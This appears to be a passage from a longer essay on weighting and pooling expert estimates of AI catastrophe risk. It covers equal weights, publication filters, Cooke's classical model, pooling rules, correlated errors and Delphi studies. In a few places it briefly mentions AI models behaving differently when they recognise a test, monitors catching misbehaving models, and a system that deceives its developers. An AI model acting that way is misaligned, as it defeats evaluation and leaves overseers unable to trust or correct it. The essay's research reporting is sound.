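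Getting the date right also matters less for some questions than for others. ESPAI's question about long-run outcomes asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would arrive, so a person could be wrong about the date by twenty years and still be right about how bad the result would be. The sceptics in the *Roots of Disagreement* study expected very powerful AI this century and still thought catastrophe very unlikely, so not all low estimates of risk depended on slow progress.

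People who are worried about AI have made errors in both directions. Epoch AI, a research group, graded 421 people who had forecast the events of 2025. Three quarters of them gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, and most of those with experience in AI were early in their careers. They predicted test scores well. For example, they expected 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best system got 40.7%. They were less accurate about AI's effects on the world. They expected the combined annual revenue rate of three leading AI companies to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem was about a third of what they expected.

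One of their mistakes was to give only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise from "medium" to "high" its rating of the risk that its models could help someone make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which it did. The AI 2027 scenario, which forecasts that AI will transform the world within a few years, erred the other way on at least one point. The AI Futures Project concedes in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted.

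How soon AI will manage a given task is the part of the extinction question on which AI researchers have the most data and the quickest feedback. If they were decades out on mathematics, it is hard to see why anyone should trust them to within a factor of ten on extinction, where they have neither. The same doubt applies to superforecasters, who did worse on AI, and to safety specialists, whose estimates nobody has tested either. AI researchers could still be poor at dates and good at judging how a system might fail. An engineer may know whether a bridge will stand without knowing when it will open, because the date depends on money and politics. But engineers have seen thousands of bridges stand or fall, and AI researchers have no such record to learn from on extinction.

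LEAP has begun to include questions about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The institute reports that experts and superforecasters both see a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will come by 2031. Questions like these could give forecasters their first feedback on how well they predict harm from AI, although a group that predicts smaller disasters well might still be wrong about extinction.

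## How to weight answers by relevant expertise

AI researchers, safety specialists and superforecasters give very different estimates of the risk from AI, and no group has a record good enough to justify ignoring the others. Anyone who wants a single number has to decide how much each group's answers should count. A simple average of a survey's answers counts every respondent equally, even if nobody deliberately chose that weighting.

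### Equal weights

The simplest rule is to weight every answer equally. This requires no information about the respondents, and nobody can accuse the organisers of choosing weights to suit a conclusion. It works well when people make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out, but badly when most of the group lacks the relevant knowledge and makes the same mistake.

Equal weights also give whoever chooses the invitees a lot of influence over the result. Suppose someone combines ESPAI's 2,778 respondents from 2023 with the 59 safety leaders who answered in February 2026, and for simplicity treats each person as having given their group's median answer. If each person counts equally, the safety leaders get 2% of the weight and the average is 5.4%. If each group counts equally, the average is 15%. Using ESPAI's 738 respondents from 2022 instead would raise the per-person average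 to 6.5%, even though ESPAI's median answer was the same in both years.

### Filtering by publications

A stricter rule counts only people who have published on the exact question. The best-known examples are surveys about climate change. In one published in 2009, Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman asked 10,257 Earth scientists whether human activity is a significant factor in changing global temperatures, and 3,146 responded.

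| Group | Share answering yes |
|---|---|
| Economic geologists, who study ores and fuels | 47% |
| American public (from a separate poll) | 58% |
| Meteorologists | 64% |
| All Earth scientists in the survey | 82% |
| Climate scientists who published mainly on climate change | 97% |

The last row covers only 77 people. Quoting the 82% would suggest that almost one expert in five disagreed, but among the people who studied the question, only about one in forty did. Economic geologists were less likely to say yes than the public, so expertise in a neighbouring field did not bring their answers closer to those of the specialists.

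Ten years later, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, repeated the survey and received 2,780 responses. They verified self-described climate experts by counting how many papers each had published on climate change. Of the 153 experts they confirmed, 98.7% said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, including everyone with at least 20 recent papers on the subject. Agreement among meteorologists had risen from 64% to 91%.

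Some people want to filter surveys about AI in the same way. They can argue that a computer vision researcher is to AI safety what an economic geologist is to climate science. Estimates of the risk also rise with specialisation, from 5% among AI researchers to 25% among safety specialists. Critics accused climate scientists, too, of joining the field because they were already alarmed and of depending on grants that rewarded alarm, but it would have been a mistake to ignore them for those reasons. The meteorologists later moved towards the climate scientists' view, as one would expect if the climate scientists had understood the evidence sooner.

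But specialists in the philosophy of religion are also much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, so a view is not necessarily true because it is more common among specialists. Climate scientists could check their theories against a century of thermometer readings, and their survey asked about something that had already happened. Their opinions also converged, while safety specialists' estimates range from 5% to 95%. Other AI researchers have not moved towards the specialists either, since ESPAI's median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023.

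A publication filter is also less neutral in AI safety than in climate science. A scientist who doubts that people are warming the planet can publish climate research that says so, and the filter will include that scientist. But an AI researcher who thinks that loss of control is a fantasy will rarely write papers about it, so the filter will remove many sceptics. The economist Richard Tol listed estimates of agreement on climate change that ran from 7% to 100%, and the 7% came from a group selected for being unconvinced. Restricting an AI survey to staff of safety organisations risks the opposite error of selecting people who are already convinced. A filter based on conference papers would avoid that but miss specialists who publish mainly in blog posts and company reports.

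The comparison with climate science is therefore weak for extinction but better for narrower questions. For example, safety specialists have measured whether current models behave differently when they recognise a test. Most AI researchers have not, so a reader should give the specialists' answers to that question most of the weight.

### Self-ratings and nominations

One extra question is enough to ask respondents how much they know. Counting only the ESPAI respondents who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines would nearly double the headline figure of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment.

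In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts chose which of 24 risks they knew enough about to rate. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity in these ratings, but eighth when all the experts, whatever their specialism, named the three risks that concerned them most. The questions differed, so letting experts choose which risks to rate may not be the only reason for the gap. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. If so, letting them choose raises the estimates for every risk.

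People are also poor judges of their own expertise. Someone who has read two alarming books may rate their expertise higher than a careful researcher does, because the researcher knows how much remains unclear. Organisers of AI surveys could check self-ratings against publications, as Myers and colleagues did, or give respondents a short test on the main arguments.

Another method is to ask members of the field whose judgement they trust. This can find good people who haven't published, and it produces a panel that the field respects, but respected experts may not be accurate. The article on Roger Cooke's weighting method in Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, reports that in the few studies where experts rated each other, the ratings correlated negatively with performance. Weighting experts by how often other researchers cited them did about as well as weighting them equally. This evidence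 is weak, but it fits Tetlock's finding that famous political experts tended to be less accurate than obscure ones.

Another problem with nominations in AI safety is that people tend to nominate those they know. A chain of nominations that began with Yudkowsky would produce a very different panel from one that began with Narayanan. Organisers could reduce the problem by asking each person to name someone whose conclusions they reject but whose reasoning they respect.

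### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s, Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to weight experts' answers by their measured accuracy. Analysts have since used his "classical model" to study nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Along with the questions under study, whose answers nobody knows, the experts answer test questions from the same field that the analysts can check immediately or soon afterward.

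For each quantity, such as next year's number of salmonella infections, an expert gives three figures. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest figure, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. These figures divide the possible values into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values over many questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, set out how the analysts then score the expert. They calculate

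2 × M × the sum over the four bands of s × ln(s ÷ p),

where M is the number of test questions, s is the share of true values that fell in a band and p is the share that should have. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a total at least this large by chance. A score near 1 is excellent, and one below 0.05 suggests that the expert's ranges are wrong.

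An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which is higher the more an expert's answers concentrate the probability, compared with spreading it evenly over the whole range of plausible values. The weight is

calibration × information, if calibration reaches a threshold, and zero if it does not.

Analysts then scale the weights so they add up to 100%. The table shows three imaginary experts who each answered ten test questions, with a threshold of 0.05. The information scores are invented.

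| Expert | True values in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Ben | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 60% |
| Carla | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0% |

Ana has the best possible calibration score on ten questions. Ben's score is lower but still acceptable, and he gets more weight than Ana because his answers are more precise. Carla's answers are the most precise, but her ranges contained only four of the ten true values when they should have contained nine, so she gets no weight.

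Carla's problem is common. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that about three quarters of 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. To test whether some experts were really better than others, they shuffled the answers at random among each panel's members 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, when luck alone would be expected to produce that result in two or three.

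### Do accuracy weights beat equal weights?

In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the model on 33 studies. They set accuracy weights using 80% of each study's test questions, then compared them with equal weights on the rest. Accuracy weights got a better combined score for calibration and information in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. With 16 more studies, Cooke and colleagues found that accuracy weights scored better in 42 of 49.

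Accuracy weights did better than equal weights because they gave more precise answers, and this large gain in information outweighed a small loss in calibration. On the questions held back for testing, the average calibration score was 0.43 with accuracy weights and 0.54 with equal weights.

Earlier tests had given mixed results. Robert Clemen, who first raised the problem of testing the model on new questions, found that accuracy weights did better in nine of 14 studies, too few to rule out luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis but none in a larger one. In these tests, researchers removed one question at a time, weighted the experts by their accuracy on the rest, and used those weights to predict the missing answer. Colson and Cooke explain why this is unfair using two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. If the coin has landed heads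 and tails equally often, the experts should get equal weight. But removing one tail gives the expert who favours heads four times the weight of the other. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, even though the missing result is a tail.

That is a good defence, but Cooke invented the model and helped write both evaluations, which mainly use the model's own scores. Cooke and colleagues also measured how far each method's central estimate was from the truth. The usual method of averaging everyone's middle figures typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as those from combining their full ranges with accuracy weights, and 1.46 times as large as those from combining the ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the experts' ranges rather than from weighting them by accuracy.

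The model would suit forecasts of AI progress. Organisers could ask for ranges for test scores, companies' revenues or the number of recorded accidents, then use the results a year later to weight the same people's longer-term forecasts. LEAP already asks such questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions, which a panel could manage but which would make a survey like ESPAI much longer. Cooke and his co-authors discourage mailing questionnaires to large numbers of experts to measure uncertainty, and write that "expert surveys should be sharply distinguished from structured expert judgment".

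The model is much less useful for questions about extinction. Analysts have used it almost entirely for estimates of quantities, and scoring the probabilities of events takes many more test questions. The best test questions are predictions about the same subject, but a prediction about AI causing extinction can't serve as one, so analysts would have to ask about progress or smaller accidents instead. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Weights based on how well experts predict test scores might therefore favour the wrong people on extinction.

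### Combining three medians

Even with agreed weights, there is more than one way to combine probabilities. The median AI researcher in ESPAI gave 5%, the median safety leader in the February 2026 survey gave 25%, and the median superforecaster in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave 0.38%. Linear pooling takes the ordinary average:

(5% + 25% + 0.38%) ÷ 3 = 10.1%.

The main alternative uses odds. The three medians correspond to odds of 0.0526 (0.05 ÷ 0.95), 0.3333 and 0.0038. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

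(0.0526 × 0.3333 × 0.0038)^(1/3) = 0.041, or a probability of 3.9%.

Odds are necessary here because the geometric mean of plain probabilities gives contradictory results. If one person gives rain a 1% chance and another gives it 99%, the geometric mean is about 10%. But the geometric mean of their probabilities for no rain is also about 10%, and the two should add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives a 50% chance of rain and a 50% chance of no rain.

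The next table applies three sets of weights. Someone who thinks studying the danger directly matters most might use the second row, and someone who trusts forecasting records might use the third.

| AI researchers | Safety specialists | Superforecasters | Linear pool | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 16.5% | 10.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 6.2% | 1.6% |

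The same three medians can therefore produce pooled estimates from 1.6% to 16.5%, and the choice of pooling rule matters about as much as the weights. In the equal linear pool, the specialists' answer accounts for 8.3 of the 10.1 percentage points. If the superforecasters had said 0.038% instead of 0.38%, the linear pool would have fallen only to 10.0%, but the geometric mean would have dropped from 3.9% to 1.8%.

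Linear pooling suits a reader who believes that one of the groups is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean suits a reader who thinks that each group has part of the truth and that a very low estimate reflects real knowledge. However, people's answers about tiny risks depend heavily on the format of the question, and the geometric mean gives those answers a lot of influence. A single estimate of 0% would make it zero, whatever the other estimates were.

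The three surveys used different questions in different years, so none of these results is an estimate of a well-defined risk. The superforecasters estimated only extinction from AI. The other two questions included disempowerment, and the one for safety leaders also included other causes. Some of the gap between 0.38% and 25% must come from these differences, and weighting the answers can't remove that part. Pooling the groups properly would require first asking them all the same question in the same month.

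### How many independent opinions there are

A large survey looks more reliable than a small one, but only if its respondents make different mistakes. Suppose that everyone's errors have the same spread, and that any two people's errors have an average correlation of r. The average answer of n people is then only as precise as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

people whose errors are independent. For ESPAI's 2,778 respondents and a correlation of 0.1, this is 2,778 ÷ 278.7, or about ten people.

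| Average correlation between errors | 59 respondents count as | 2,778 respondents count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 37 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 |

If the correlation between respondents' errors is 0.1, ESPAI's large sample is hardly more informative than the 59 safety leaders. The effective sample size can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is 10 in this case, so inviting another 20,000 researchers would make almost no difference. Adding people who are likely to make different mistakes, such as economists or engineers who investigate accidents, would help more.

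Nobody knows how correlated respondents' errors about extinction are. The spread of their answers isn't enough to tell, because people can disagree widely and still all be too high or all be too low. The best clue is that AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated AI's progress. This shared error suggests that a correlation of 0.1 is not a pessimistic guess.

This limit applies only to estimating the risk, and a large sample is still useful for finding out what AI researchers believe.

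### Giving each sub-question to its own experts

Every method so far asks people for a single estimate of the whole risk, including the parts outside their expertise. Organisers could instead split the question into parts, from how capable AI will become to how society will respond, and put each part to the people who study it. Neither AI researchers nor political scientists would then have to guess about the other's field. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels, each with its own test questions, for studies that cover several disciplines.

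This would also make it easier to weight people by accuracy, because some forecasts can be checked against what happens, such as those about what AI can do, how often monitors catch a misbehaving model and how quickly governments pass laws. Each panel could use Cooke's method where such checks are possible.

Multiplying the panels' estimates compounds their errors. Suppose that catastrophe requires five things to happen, and that the true probability of each, given the ones before it, is 50%. The true risk is then 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If every panel says 60%, the combined estimate is 7.8%, and if every panel says 40%, it is 1.0%. An error of only ten percentage points by each panel can produce combined estimates that differ by a factor of almost eight. If some panels are too high and others too low, the errors partly cancel, but panels that read the same news may well err in the same direction.

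Cautious experts can also push the result down without meaning to. Suppose each of the five steps really has a 95% chance, but experts dislike sounding so sure and say 85%. The true risk is 77%, but the calculation gives 44%. The error grows with more steps, so someone who wants a low number can get one by splitting the question further.

Each panel must also know what to assume about the earlier steps. Political scientists who estimate whether governments could contain a dangerous system will answer differently depending on whether they imagine a clumsy chatbot or a system that has already deceived its developers. Multiplying their answer about the chatbot by the other panels' answers about the deceptive system would give a meaningless result. Finally, the calculation covers only the route to disaster that its designers thought of. An estimate of the total risk from AI would need similar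 calculations for misuse and other routes, and some allowance for routes nobody has imagined.

Breaking the risk into separate estimates is better for showing where people disagree than for producing a final number. If two groups agree about AI capabilities but differ tenfold on the probability that people can correct an AI's bad goals, they know which evidence to look for. They could also estimate the whole risk before seeing the calculated result, then explain any large gap between the two figures.

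### Structured discussion

A different approach is to let people learn from each other before anyone combines their answers. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Because the answers are anonymous, participants judge a famous scientist's argument without knowing who made it.

Saeri and colleagues, who are mainly at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, ran such a study in three rounds between September and November 2025. To qualify, the 272 experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. For each risk in their own area, they divided 100% among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and 214 experts completed all three rounds.

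On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that AI systems with dangerous capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments took no new precautions, and a 21% chance for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12%. The estimate for misaligned AI systems fell from about 17% to 9%.

These numbers cannot be pooled with estimates of extinction. They look far more alarming than ESPAI's, but "catastrophic" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things like democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody would count if it caused losses that large.

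It is also tempting to combine the 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new precautions, and the others at least 5%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 89%.

The experts never estimated that combined chance, and the calculation is wrong because one disaster could belong to several categories. The researchers advise against combining the figures, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

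The study combines several of the methods above and shares their weaknesses. Its experts chose their own subjects. Colleagues nominated some of them, and others volunteered through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than experts in general, and that they specialise in AI risk, not forecasting. The study gave equal weight to everyone who rated a risk and didn't require anyone to answer test questions.

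After three rounds of discussion, the experts still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for misalignment and dangerous capabilities, where there are no past cases to count. The forecasters and safety researchers in the *Roots of Disagreement* study also barely converged, even after weeks of argument. A Delphi study can remove disagreements caused by misread definitions, but some people will still start from different assumptions about how the world works.

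Discussion can also make people's errors more alike. Someone who sees that most of the panel answered 10% may move towards 10% without learning anything. The group looks more certain even though it contains fewer independent opinions. Organisers can check for this by publishing answers from before and after the discussion, along with each person's reason for changing. If people mostly moved towards the middle and could not name an argument that persuaded them, it is better to pool the first-round answers.
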